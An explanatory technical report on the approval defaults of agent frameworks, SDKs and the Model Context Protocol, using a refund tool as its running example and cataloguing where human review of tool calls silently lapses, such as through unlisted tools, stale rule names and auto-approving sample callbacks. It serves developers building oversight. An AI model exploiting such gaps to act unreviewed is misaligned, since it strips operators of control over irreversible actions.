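# Approval defaults in agent frameworks, SDKs and tool protocols

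## What happens when a model calls a tool, and where a person can be asked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are pieces of software that can act for it, such as a search function, a database query or a payment service. Developers often build agents with a framework or SDK (software development kit), a library that sends the model's requests to the right code, returns the results and repeats this until the task ends.

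If a developer gives an agent a tool that issues refunds and sets nothing else, whether anyone sees a refund before the money goes out depends mostly on the library's approval default. This default is what the library does with a tool call when the developer has set no approval option. Some libraries run the tool at once, some wait for a person, and some refuse. The refund case is realistic, since *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide to tools for developers, gives issuing refunds for a lost order as one of its first examples.

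### One tool call from start to finish

A tool call is a model's structured request to run software with given arguments. The developer sends the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. When a customer writes in about a lost parcel, the model may reply with text, or it may emit the name `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. This output is only data, so the library has to parse it, find the function with that name, run the function with those arguments and append the result to the conversation. The library then calls the model again, and the model either answers or emits another call.

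```
while True:
    reply = model(messages, tools)
    messages.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls: break
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        # <-- an approval step would sit here
        result = run(call.name, call.arguments)
        messages.append(result)
```

An approval step makes a tool call wait for a decision before running. The step belongs inside the inner loop because one reply can contain several calls, and each may need its own decision.

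Anthropic writes in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". The code around the model therefore determines whether a person sees the refund before it goes through. A developer can write "check with a manager before refunding" into the model's instructions, which makes some outputs more likely than others, but if the model emits the call anyway, the loop runs it. Even a loop written without a library has a default, which is to run the call. OpenAI's sample code, for example, parses the arguments and calls the function on the next line, although that function only returns a horoscope, so running it without approval is harmless.

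Pausing takes more work than the one marked line suggests, because the person may take an hour to answer. Libraries handle this by ending the run early and resuming it later. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in its Agents SDK. Instead of executing the tool, the run records an interruption and returns it with a saved state. The application approves or rejects each pending item, then resumes the same run from that state. *Tool Approvals*, from the documentation for the TypeScript agent library AI SDK, describes a similar pattern with two calls. The first returns an approval request, the application adds a response to the conversation, and the second runs the tool. If an application never checks for pending requests, the run stays unfinished and the refund isn't paid.

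What a reviewer sees depends on how the developer wrote the tool. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, which leaves the model fewer things to get wrong. Its example is `submit_refund()`, which has no parameters because the developer's code supplies the order number. But an approval prompt that shows only the name and arguments of this call would not include the order or the amount, so the developer would have to fetch them for the prompt separately.

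### Four places where the decision can sit

The loop runs inside a larger program, and the refund happens on somebody else's computers. Code that can hold the call back is therefore in four places: the library, the finished product, the tool's server, and the model provider's systems.

The library controls the marked line, and its default applies to everyone who builds on it and changes nothing.

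The finished product can add to that or take away from it. It is often built around a host application, the program the user interacts with, which can show a confirmation prompt whatever the underlying library does. The way a vendor's own product handles approvals is a poor guide to how its SDK handles them. OpenAI warns that applications built on its Responses API and Agents SDK do not automatically inherit Auto-review, a feature of its coding product Codex, and that developers have to add review to their own code.

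The refund takes effect on the tool's server, which can refuse to act until a person agrees. Stripe, the payments company, runs a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which applications connect models to tools on separate servers. The host application talks to those servers through a part called the MCP client. As of October 2026, Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* puts a "Human confirmation" badge on the entry for creating a refund. The badge marks actions that Stripe can hold for review when an agent connects with a user's own credentials. The agent passes the user a link, the user reads the details in Stripe's dashboard and clicks Approve, and Stripe issues the agent a token. The user then has to tell the agent to try again. The request expires after 24 hours if nobody approves it.

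A different mechanism applies to agents that connect with their own API key. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists refund creation among the default approval rules for keys tagged "agent", and the account holder can edit or delete the rule. *Treasury for agents* describes a broader default for Stripe's money-management tools, under which the user must review any action that moves live money.

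The developer in the opening case may therefore have human review without having set it up. If the refund tool goes through Stripe's MCP server under a user's credentials or an agent-tagged key, a person probably sees the refund. According to Stripe's description, neither default applies if the developer wrote a function that calls the payments API with an ordinary secret key. Stripe's MCP server also accepts untagged keys until the end of November 2026.

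MCP also lets any server ask the user a question before it completes a call, a feature called elicitation. Since the July 2026 revision, the server returns the question as the result of the call, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the Python SDK's standard server class binds the token that accompanies this exchange to the tool's name and arguments, so a token from an $80 refund would fail if a client attached it to an $800 one.

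The weak point is the client, where a function answers the request. The sample function in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* accepts every request with a canned reply, which the documentation recommends for tests. Nothing in the reply itself distinguishes it from a person's click. If the client has not registered a function to answer requests, the call fails with an error, which is better for a refund than automatic acceptance.

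A provider-executed tool never passes through the developer's loop, so the marked line is never reached. Anthropic's provider-executed tools are web search, web fetch, code execution and tool search. The company's servers run them, often several times within one request, and the work is normally complete by the time the application receives the response. AI SDK's approval rules do not cover such tools either. Sometimes the response arrives before a provider-executed tool has run, for example when the model calls one alongside one of the developer's own tools, but this results from the order of execution and nobody designed it as a review. The "paused turn" that Anthropic's API sometimes returns means that the server's loop hit its iteration limit, and it is not an approval step. Unless the provider offers its own approval option, the developer can only enable the tool or leave it out.

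A tool call runs only if every place on its path allows it. If even one of them holds refunds for approval, a person is asked about the refund. Approval in one place does not carry over to the others, so a user may see two prompts for the same refund. Stripe notes that its confirmation is separate from the approval setting in the user's MCP client and recommends turning that setting on as well.

### Four things that approval is not

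Developers have other controls over what an agent does, and it is easy to mistake one of them for an approval step.

The bluntest control is choosing which tools the model can see. Leaving the refund tool off the list prevents refunds more reliably than any prompt would. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows an MCP server to return a shorter list to a caller with fewer permissions. Including a tool on the list doesn't determine whether its calls wait for a person's approval.

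Authentication, which settles whose account the agent acts in, is different from approval of a particular action. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* gives an example in which a refund agent, built on the open-source framework Portia AI, needs a person to act twice in one run. At the start, the person grants access to a Gmail inbox through OAuth, the usual login-and-consent screen. Several steps later, the person types "y" to approve one particular refund. The OAuth grant is a standing permission rather than an approval. Such permissions can outlast a single run, and a session that a user authorizes with Stripe's MCP server stays valid for up to 14 days.

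A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach. It limits the damage from a bad shell command. It does little about a refund, because the refund leaves through a network connection that the developer opened on purpose. OpenAI, in its advice for cybersecurity agents, tells developers to enforce filesystem, network and identity limits in addition to reviewing calls. (Stripe uses "sandbox" for something else, a test environment without real money.)

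Automatic content checks, which OpenAI calls guardrails, come closest to approval, but their usefulness depends on when they run. An output guardrail checks the agent's final answer, after any refund made during the run has gone out. An input guardrail checks the request that starts the run, and in a chain of several agents it runs only for the first. A tool guardrail attached to the refund function can check the amount at the right time, before the call, but it can't show the call to anybody.

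### Who or what does the approving

An approval step waits for a decision, which may or may not come from a person. OpenAI describes its review step as a pause in which "a person or policy" approves or rejects the action, and it suggests handing the proposed action to a separate reviewer, which could be another model. AI SDK distinguishes these cases in its records. A rule can approve a call automatically, deny it automatically, send it to the user, or let it run with no approval record. The documentation's sample payment tool denies anyone who is not an administrator, sends an administrator's payments above 1,000 to a person, and lets smaller ones through.

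Many libraries leave the decision to an approval callback, a function written by the developer that approves or rejects a tool call, with or without asking a person. OpenAI's sample code prints "Approval required" for each pending call and then approves it. The AI SDK's sample attaches the reason "User confirmed the file can be deleted" to an approval that no user gave. Both samples are meant to show the mechanics, but a developer who pastes either into a product gets an approval step that logs approvals without asking anyone.

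In a headless run, no person is present to answer a prompt, so either a rule or a model has to decide, or the call has to fail. OpenAI advises, again for cybersecurity work, that the system fail closed, meaning the action does not happen if the review times out.

### Two defaults to look for

A reader of a library's documentation needs to find two defaults, and the documentation may state only one of them clearly.

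Libraries differ in whether an approval step exists when the developer has set nothing. Under run by default, the tool executes unless the developer has marked it as needing approval. Under deny by default, the library refuses a call that needs approval unless a rule, a callback or a person has approved it. With nothing set, the refund in the opening question goes out unseen under run by default, but deny by default blocks it if the library counts it as a call that needs approval.

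The approval step also has to handle unlisted tools, which are tools that the developer's approval settings do not mention. Developers write those settings for the tools they have at the time, and an MCP server's list of tools may change later. As of October 2026, AI SDK runs a tool without asking for approval if the tool has no rule or the approval function returns nothing for it. A developer's rule for deleting files therefore does not cover a different tool that a colleague adds a month later. A host application might sort new tools by their tool annotations, which are hints the MCP server writes about each tool, such as that it only reads data. However, the protocol requires clients to distrust these hints unless they trust the server.

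These two defaults, together with any changes the developer and the product team have made, determine a product's supervision level, meaning which of its tool calls wait for a person's decision before they run. That level can drop even if nobody changes the settings. The Portia example pauses on a tool named `create_refund`, but Stripe's server, as of October 2026, lists no tool of that name. Refunds now go through `stripe_api_write`, which also updates customers, cancels subscriptions and deletes coupons. The example's rule would match nothing on the current list, leaving Stripe's own confirmation as the only check before a refund. Changing the rule to match `stripe_api_write` would restore the pause, but a person would then be prompted for every write the agent makes.

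## What the Model Context Protocol asks of applications

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets no approval default. Its specification recommends that applications let a person refuse a tool call, but an application that never requests approval can still conform. The server also has no way to verify that anyone approved a call. An agent connected to an MCP server therefore gets whatever approval step its host application or agent library provides, and some provide none.

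### How a host finds and calls a tool

Suppose a shop's support staff use a chat application whose assistant can issue refunds. The application is the host and contains the client, and the payments company might run the server.

The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its tool definitions, and the host passes these to the model. A tool definition has no field for requiring approval. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request. Under the July 2026 revision, the request for an $80 refund would look like this:

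```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": {"order": "1042", "amount": 80},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
         {"name": "shop-chat", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

A host that wants a person's approval for a tool call has to get it after the model picks the tool and before the client sends the request. The Model Context Protocol's diagram of the exchange doesn't show an approval step. Its only participants are the model, the client and the server, and the call comes directly after the model's selection.

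### The request carries no evidence of approval

The `_meta` block holds the protocol version, the client's name and version, and the optional features the client supports. No field names an approver or records that a prompt appeared. If one host shows the refund to a manager and another runs it overnight with nobody present, both send the same request. An architecture diagram from March 2025, reproduced in uithub (2025), shows a "User- or model-initiated action" as a single arrow, followed by the same request to the server in either case.

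A host could add its own approval record in `_meta`, which the Model Context Protocol's schema reference describes as a place for additional metadata. But a server written by someone else would not be built to interpret the extra key, and the record would still be only the client's own claim that the user approved. The user's credentials don't prove approval either, because a user can log in without approving a particular refund.

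A server that needs a person's answer has to request it through the elicitation feature described earlier. In the announcement of the July 2026 revision by Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says its server could do this before creating a new project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. The server still depends on the client to put the question to a person. Stripe avoids this by having the person confirm in Stripe's own dashboard.

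An auditor can learn from the server's logs that a refund ran and which client and account requested it. Unless the server itself requested confirmation, only the host's records can show that a person approved the refund.

### What the specification recommends and what it requires

The specification's page on tools states that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model". This seems to conflict with another statement a few lines away, that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls.

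The two are compatible because the specification uses SHOULD as defined in RFC 2119, which fixes the meaning of such words for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for a valid reason after weighing the consequences. The implementer does not have to publish that reason. A critic can fairly question why a host runs every MCP call without asking, but this behavior does not by itself show that the host violates the protocol.

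The recommendation is also vague. A stop button might satisfy "the ability to deny" without a prompt before each call. The page recommends confirmation prompts "for operations" and later for "sensitive operations", but doesn't define which operations are sensitive. It also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call so they can catch malicious or accidental data leaks.

All of these recommendations are marked SHOULD. The page uses MUST for other requirements, such as validating inputs and limiting the rate of calls. A client that connects over HTTP must also discard any tool whose definition contains an invalid header setting. A client can therefore conform without asking anyone before it uses a tool that deletes a database.

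The overview page of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), in the November 2025 revision, states as a principle that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Someone who reads only this page could take the line for a stronger requirement than it is, because the page gives "must" its standards meaning only in capitals, and here the word is in lower case. The maintainers add that MCP itself cannot enforce the principle. The line also doesn't specify whether consent covers one call or every later call to the same tool, so a host that asks once, when the user installs the server, could claim to have complied.

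The human-in-the-loop wording is as old as the Model Context Protocol. The tools page of November 2024 already has both statements and the same advice about prompts. The revisions of June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 keep the recommendation, as does the latest text on the official site. The March 2025 revision introduced tool annotations. The July 2026 revision rebuilt much of the protocol, but none of the nine major and twelve minor changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) changes this wording.

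### Tool annotations and their default values

A host that asks for approval has to choose which calls to ask about. Tool annotations are meant to help with that choice by letting a server's author attach up to four yes-or-no hints to each tool. A March blog post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the default value a client should assume for any hint the author leaves out.

| Hint | What "true" means | Value when absent |
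|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with external entities | true |

These are worst-case values, so a tool with no annotations counts as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. The maintainers made annotations optional to keep servers easy to write, and many servers ship without them.

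Each server describes its own tools, and the protocol has no way to check the descriptions, so a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 therefore makes the rule against trusting annotations from unknown servers mandatory (a MUST), but it leaves clients to decide which servers to trust. According to the March post, most clients trust a server once the user has chosen to install it.

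This problem came up when the maintainers first discussed annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The maintainers compromised by calling all annotations hints and leaving it up to each client how much weight to give them.

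The objection is strongest against hints that remove an approval prompt. If a client believes an unknown server that wrongly marks a tool as read-only, the user may lose files, whereas a false destructive label leads at worst to an unnecessary prompt.

Even an accurate annotation describes only one tool. Searching a mailbox is read-only, so a host that skips prompts for read-only tools will run the search without asking the user. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an agent becomes open to data theft when it can read private data, is exposed to text from strangers, and can send information out. A mailbox search can provide both the private data and the text from strangers. Whether it is dangerous depends on whether the agent also has a tool, perhaps from a different server, that can send data out.

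Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026. Some were aimed at this gap, but none appears in the July list of changes. Even if adopted, new annotations would carry information from the server to the host, so the server would still receive no indication of whether a person had approved a call.

### A refund tool with no annotations

Suppose the payments server offers two tools, `find_order` and `issue_refund`, and its author has annotated neither. A host that applies the default values prompts for both, so staff have to click through a prompt for every order they look up as well as every refund. Marking `find_order` as read-only would remove the prompts for lookups, if the host trusts the server.

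Not every host applies the default values. OpenAI's coding product Codex had a different rule in February 2026, after a code change titled *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*. In simplified form, the rule was:

```
ask if  destructiveHint is set to true
    or (readOnlyHint is set to false
        and openWorldHint is set to true)
```

Each condition requires a value that the server has set, so the rule does not call for approval when all the hints are missing, even though the specification's default values would make the same tool destructive. The change did give the destructive hint priority when a tool is marked as both read-only and destructive. Such tools had previously run without a prompt. An earlier change, *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers*, had extended these prompts to servers that users add themselves. Until then, the check had covered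 only tools that came through Codex's own apps connection.

Codex seems to have started prompting for unannotated tools by April. In *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Vaughan warns server authors that a query tool without annotations will trigger prompts in Codex. Vaughan's blog is independent of OpenAI, and he may have assumed that Codex follows the specification's default values. But a proposal in the Codex repository that month was to skip the default prompt for unannotated tools, which would make little sense if Codex had no such prompt. The proposal may have been adopted for other modes, but Codex's newer "writes" mode treats unannotated tools as writes and prompts for them, according to Vaughan (2026) in *The Writes Mode*. The safest way to check the other modes is to try an unannotated tool in the release that the product uses.

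A refund adds a record to the ledger and deletes nothing, so the refund tool's author could honestly annotate the tool as not destructive. If the shop runs its own payments system, the author might also mark the tool's domain as closed, because the maintainers accept that the meaning of "external" depends on where the server runs. Under the February rule, Codex would then have issued the refund without asking.

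| Annotations on `issue_refund` | Codex rule, February 2026 | Codex "writes" mode, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No prompt | Prompt |
| Not read-only, destructive | Prompt | Prompt |
| Not read-only, not destructive, closed domain | No prompt | Prompt |
| Read-only (a false claim) | No prompt | No prompt |

The "writes" mode does better because it skips the prompt only when a tool is explicitly declared read-only, though it can't detect a false declaration. Users who don't want to rely on the hints can set Codex's approval behavior for each server or tool to `auto`, `prompt` or `approve`, the values listed in OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*.

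### The case for and against leaving it to the host

Developers who write their own host can build on an official MCP SDK. The July 2026 announcement lists the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs in the project's top support tier and mentions no approval step in any of them. The specification's advice about approval prompts is for applications, so developers should assume that the client will send a call as soon as their code requests it, and add the prompt themselves. A layer above the client may supply one, as OpenAI's API does for remote MCP servers.

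One argument for this arrangement is that many hosts have no user to ask. GitHub warns that its Copilot cloud agent will use a configured MCP server's tools without asking for approval. If the specification required a prompt before every call, a product like this would have to break the rule or approve its own requests. According to the March post on annotations, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies adopting MCP want richer annotations than currently exist.

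The host can also assess risk better than a server can, because it has the list of tools available from all servers in a session. It can detect when a mailbox search and a tool for sending messages are both present, while each server has information only about its own tools. No server could check whether a host was following a stricter rule, because approved and unapproved requests look the same.

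A host without a user must still handle calls that would normally need approval, and the result can be confusing. On OpenAI's community forum, a user of Codex 0.125.0-alpha.3 reports running it from a command with its approval policy set to "never". In two restricted sandbox modes, MCP calls failed with the message "user cancelled MCP tool call", even though that policy tells Codex not to ask the user for approval. The same tool worked in "danger-full-access" mode. This is one person's report, and the cause is unconfirmed.

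The main argument against leaving approval to the host is that hosts aren't required to ask the user. A server's author may mark a tool as destructive and expect the host to prompt, while the host treats installation of the server as consent. The project's own writing sometimes assumes that a prompt exists. In the release candidate announcement for the July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes interfaces that a server can display inside the host, and promises that actions started there go through "the same audit and consent path" as a direct tool call. If the host has no consent path for direct tool calls, these actions won't require consent either.

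The existence of headless hosts is a good reason not to require a prompt for every call, but a weaker reason to exempt hosts from disclosing whether they prompt at all. GitHub already warns customers that a product running with no user present will not ask for approval. The protocol could require hosts to make the same disclosure to servers, perhaps in `_meta`. Servers would have to take it on trust, as clients already do with tool annotations.

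## Finding the default in general-purpose frameworks

The Model Context Protocol leaves approval to the host application, and a developer who builds a host on a general-purpose framework usually starts without an approval step. By default, LangChain, Vercel's AI SDK, Strands Agents, Agno, Letta and the Laravel AI SDK all run a tool as soon as the model calls it. Once a developer turns approval on, most of these frameworks require it only for the tools the developer has named, while Strands requires it for every tool the developer has not exempted.

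### How to read a default

The quickest place to start is the signature of the function that creates a tool and that of the function that creates the agent. Each signature lists the function's arguments and their default values. An approval option usually has a name containing "approval", "confirm", "interrupt" or "human".

In LangChain, an open-source library for building agents, an ordinary Python function can serve as a tool, so the only place to look for an approval default is the signature of `create_agent`, the function that builds the agent. Only three of its fifteen arguments could hold back a tool call. `middleware` defaults to an empty sequence, and `interrupt_before` and `interrupt_after` default to `None`. If the developer sets none of them, LangChain runs the tools the model calls without waiting for approval.

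The signature also shows whether the option is set on the tool or on the agent, which matters when a team reuses a tool. A flag on the tool normally moves with it, but copying the tool into a second agent doesn't copy a setting on the first agent, so a refund that required a manager's approval in the first agent runs immediately in the second.

The reference entry for the approval option should state the default when the option isn't set and the default for tools it doesn't list. Some entries state neither. *HostedMcpServerToolApprovalMode.cs*, a source file in Microsoft's .NET libraries, defines an approval option for tools on a hosted MCP server. The option can require approval for every call, for no call, or according to two lists of tool names, one for "always" and one for "never". The file doesn't make any of these the default or define what happens to a tool on neither list, so a developer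 has to find both defaults elsewhere or run the code.

The phrase "by default" can mislead because it often describes what happens after the developer has added something. The Strands reference states that all tools require approval by default, but this applies only to agents with its approval handler. A Strands agent without the handler runs tools without requiring approval.

A quickstart is usually the shortest program that works, so it tends to leave options unset. The first example for `create_agent` builds a weather agent, asks it about San Francisco and prints the results, with no code for handling an approval request. If the library paused for approval before every tool call, the example would stop before it reached an answer. But quickstarts mostly use harmless tools, and a library that required approval only for writes would also run a weather lookup without asking.

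The last step is therefore to run a tool that changes something, with nothing set. This version for LangChain appends to a list instead of moving money:

```python
from importlib.metadata import version
from langchain.agents import create_agent

ran = []

def issue_refund(order: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refund an order."""
    ran.append((order, amount))
    return "Refund issued"

agent = create_agent(model="anthropic:claude-sonnet-5",
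                     tools=[issue_refund])
result = agent.invoke({"messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Refund $80 on order 1042."}]})

asked = [call["name"] for m in result["messages"]
         for call in getattr(m, "tool_calls", [])]
print(version("langchain"), asked, ran)
```

According to the documentation, the refund should appear in both lists. If it appears in `asked` but `ran` is empty, the library paused or refused. A refusal normally leaves an error message after the call, while a pause leaves nothing. If both lists are empty, the model never called the tool, so the test is inconclusive and needs a more direct prompt. Printing the version records which release was tested. To find out how a framework treats unlisted tools, the developer can turn on approval for one tool and repeat the test with a tool that isn't in the approval settings.

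### LangChain

An agent made with `create_agent` alternates between a model step and a tools step. To add an approval step, the developer puts `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware` in the `middleware` list. Middleware is code that LangChain runs at set points in the loop. `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware` checks tool calls after the model replies and before the tools run, and it needs a checkpointer to store the paused run.

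The middleware's one required argument, `interrupt_on`, maps tool names to rules. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the middleware automatically approves any tool without an entry in the mapping. An empty mapping would therefore satisfy the signature, but the middleware would approve every tool automatically. LangChain thus runs a tool by default in two cases, when the agent doesn't use the middleware and when the mapping omits the tool.

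This example uses each kind of rule:

```python
from langgraph.checkpoint.memory import InMemorySaver
from langchain.agents.middleware import HumanInTheLoopMiddleware
from langchain.agents import create_agent

def over_50(request) -> bool:
    args = request.tool_call["args"]
    return args.get("amount", float("inf")) > 50

agent = create_agent(
    model="anthropic:claude-sonnet-5",
    tools=[find_order, cancel_order, issue_refund, email_customer],
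    middleware=[HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(interrupt_on={
        "find_order": False,       # runs
        "cancel_order": True,      # always waits
        "issue_refund": {          # waits above $50
            "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"],
            "when": over_50,
        },
        # email_customer has no entry, so it runs
    })],
    checkpointer=InMemorySaver(),
)
```

Setting a tool to `False` in the mapping has the same effect as leaving it out, but it is still worth doing because colleagues can then see which tools somebody judged safe and which nobody considered.

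`True` holds every call to the tool until a reviewer approves it, edits its arguments, rejects it, or responds in place of the tool. Responding is meant for tools that ask a person something. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* warns against using it to turn down an action, because the model receives the reply as a successful result. A manager who types "no, this order isn't eligible" as a response instead of a rejection would stop the refund, but the agent might continue as if it had gone through. Listing only `approve` and `reject`, as the refund rule above does, prevents this mistake.

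LangChain passes each proposed call to the `when` function, available since version 1.3.3. The call waits for review if the function returns `True` and runs if it returns `False`. The function in the example treats a missing amount as infinite, so a call without an amount waits. If it used zero instead, the call would run without review.

LangChain runs the `when` function again when the agent resumes, and this can undo a reviewer's decision. Suppose refunds need approval once the day's total exceeds $1,000. A refund pauses at 11:50 p.m., and the manager rejects it at 12:10 a.m., after the total has reset to zero. The function now returns `False`, so LangChain ignores the rejection and the refund goes out. The documentation warns about this and tells developers to make the function return the same result for the same call. The function should therefore depend only on the call's arguments,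 not on clocks, running totals or anything else that may change while a person is deciding.

A misspelled name also produces no warning. If the mapping contains `issue_refunds` but the tool is called `issue_refund`, the tool has no entry and runs under the documented rule. One protection is to build the mapping in code from the agent's tool list, setting every tool to `True` and then switching individual ones to `False`. Tools added later would then require approval by default.

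Before the middleware existed, LangChain's *How to add a human-in-the-loop for tools* had developers write their own approval function and place it between the model and the code that ran the tools. A later prebuilt agent, in LangChain's *How to add human-in-the-loop processes to the prebuilt ReAct agent*, paused before its whole tools step if the developer passed `interrupt_before=["tools"]`.

LangChain's *create_react_agent* lists the function behind that prebuilt agent as deprecated, but `create_agent` still accepts `interrupt_before`. This argument applies to steps of the loop rather than tool names, so it can't leave out a tool. It is the closest LangChain comes to asking for approval of everything, but it also pauses for every order lookup and has none of the middleware's per-tool rules.

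The middleware currently defaults to `"batched"` mode, which combines all the calls that need review in one model reply into a single request. LangChain recommends the newer `"per_call"` mode, which needs version 1.4.6, and plans to make it the default in the next major release. The same tools will wait for approval in either mode, but the request and the answer will take a different form. An application that handles approvals in the old form will therefore need new code or an explicit `interrupt_mode="batched"`.

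### Vercel's AI SDK and Chat SDK

AI SDK, Vercel's TypeScript library, automatically runs any tool that has an `execute` function, which is the code that does the tool's work. If a tool doesn't have one, the application has to handle the call.

The approval option is `toolApproval`. Its rules produce the four outcomes mentioned earlier, named `'approved'`, `'denied'`, `'user-approval'` and `'not-applicable'`. The default is `'not-applicable'`, which runs the tool without leaving an approval record. An auditor who counts only approvals will therefore miss every call to a tool that has no rule.

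The tool runs if it has no rule, and also if its rule is a function that returns `undefined`, which JavaScript functions do whenever they finish without reaching a return statement. If a refund tool's rule has branches only for dollars and euros, the tool would issue a refund in yen.

The developer can also supply one function for all tools, and with it reverse the treatment of unlisted ones:

```ts
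const runsFreely = new Set(['findOrder', 'trackParcel']);

const agent = new ToolLoopAgent({
  model: 'anthropic/claude-sonnet-5.5',
  tools,
  toolApproval: ({ toolCall }) =>
    runsFreely.has(toolCall.toolName)
      ? 'not-applicable'
      : 'user-approval',
});
```

A new tool now needs approval until somebody adds it to the set. The documentation's sample is less strict. It requires approval for deleting files and for every "dynamic" tool, meaning one that the program defines while it is running, but lets other tools run without approval.

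The location of the approval setting in Vercel's AI SDK depends on the version. Version 6 introduced it as `needsApproval`, a property of the tool itself. *AI SDK 7* deprecates that property for ordinary agents and moves the rules to the agent or the individual model call, though `WorkflowAgent`, a class for long-running jobs, still uses it. Someone checking a version 6 project can find the rules in the tool definitions, but in version 7 the same tool may wait for approval in one agent and run without it in another.

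Vercel supplies scripts that rewrite old code for the new version, but warns that they can't fully determine where approval rules belong, so a person has to review that part of the upgrade. The return values also differ. In the AI SDK migration guide's example, a file-deletion tool requires approval for any path outside `/tmp/`. The old function returned `true` to request approval, and the new one returns `'user-approval'`.

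Vercel chose the opposite default for a set of tools it wrote itself. Its Chat SDK is a library for workplace chat bots, and the function `createChatTools` gives an agent ready-made tools for reading, posting, editing and deleting messages. Vercel's *Chat SDK now includes AI SDK tools* advertises "Approval by default" for tools that write. According to Chat SDK's *AI SDK Tools*, the default also covers `getUser`, which looks up any person's profile. An earlier edition of the Chat SDK guide mentions only write operations. A profile lookup changes nothing, but it can expose personal data, and a rule that required approval only for writes would miss it.

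Setting Chat SDK's `requireApproval` option to `false` removes every prompt. A developer can also pass an object with settings for individual tools. Chat SDK still requires approval for any approval-gated tool that the object leaves out, so turning off approval for adding reactions doesn't turn it off for deleting messages.

The difference between the two Vercel defaults makes sense, because the Chat SDK's developers wrote its tools and know which ones delete things, while the AI SDK's developers can't know in advance whether a user's function issues a refund or looks up the weather. A `toolApproval` rule on the agent overrides the Chat SDK's markings, so a developer who writes a general rule for other tools should test whether posting a message still waits for approval.

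### Strands Agents

Strands Agents is an open-source SDK from Amazon Web Services. Its approval step is a handler called `HumanInTheLoop`, which the developer has to pass to the agent's `interventions` argument, according to Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*. An agent without this handler has no approval step, like a LangChain agent without middleware.

Once the handler is in place, the two libraries part. Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.hitl*, the reference entry, sets `allowed_tools` to `None`, and with that value every tool waits for a person. The developer then lists the exceptions:

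```python
agent = Agent(
    tools=[find_order, cancel_order, issue_refund, email_customer],
    interventions=[HumanInTheLoop(allowed_tools=["find_order"])],
)
```

Here `email_customer` waits for approval, whereas in the LangChain example it ran, although the developer hadn't mentioned it in either case. Mistakes also do less harm here. A misspelled name in `allowed_tools` causes an unnecessary prompt, which staff will notice on the first day, whereas a misspelled name in `interrupt_on` lets the tool run without a prompt, which they may not notice until a customer complains.

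The developer can remove this advantage. A `"*"` entry in `allowed_tools` exempts every tool, which in effect disables the handler, and `["*", "!issue_refund"]` exempts every tool except `issue_refund`. The second form behaves like LangChain's mapping, including for tools added later. Anyone reviewing a Strands product should therefore check the contents of `allowed_tools` as well as whether the handler is present.

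Two further options reduce how often the handler prompts for approval, and both are off by default. With `classifier=True`, a language model rates the risk of each call not on the allowed list, and only calls rated risky go to a person. With `enable_trust=True`, a reviewer can answer "t" to approve the current call and every later call to the same tool in that session. A manager who answers "t" to an $80 refund therefore also approves an $800 refund an hour later in the same session. If both options are on, answering "t" also stops the classifier from checking that tool's arguments for the rest of the session. The handler always prompts for tools that the developer has excluded with an exclamation mark, and a refund tool belongs among them.

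### Agno, Letta and Laravel

Agno, a Python agent framework, puts the approval setting on the object that loads tools from an MCP server. In Agno's *Confirmation Required MCP Toolkit*, the argument `requires_confirmation_tools` takes a list of case-sensitive tool names. The developer has to configure any other tool separately if it should also wait for confirmation.

The example is now out of date. Its original code asks for confirmation of a tool named `SearchAgno`, but version 2 of the documentation server calls the tool `search_docs`. An old program connected to the new server would match nothing and search without asking, just as the Portia refund rule no longer matches anything on Stripe's server. Agno now shows a replacement program below the original. If the user presses Enter at the prompt without typing anything, the original treats this as yes and the replacement treats it as no.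 This default is set in the sample code rather than in the framework, but people who copy the sample also copy its default.

Letta stores agents and their tools on a server, which runs tools without approval by default. Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools* describes a `default_requires_approval` flag that developers can set on each tool. An agent copies this flag into its own setting when the developer attaches the tool, so changing the flag later affects only new attachments. If a team sets the flag on its refund tool after a bad refund, agents that already have the tool will keep issuing refunds without approval until the team also changes the setting for each of them.

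Letta's text is clear about this, but the comment in the sample code directly below it, "All agents using this tool will require approval", is wrong for agents that already have the tool. Requesting an agent's tools from the server is safer, because the response includes the `requires_approval` value that applies to each one.

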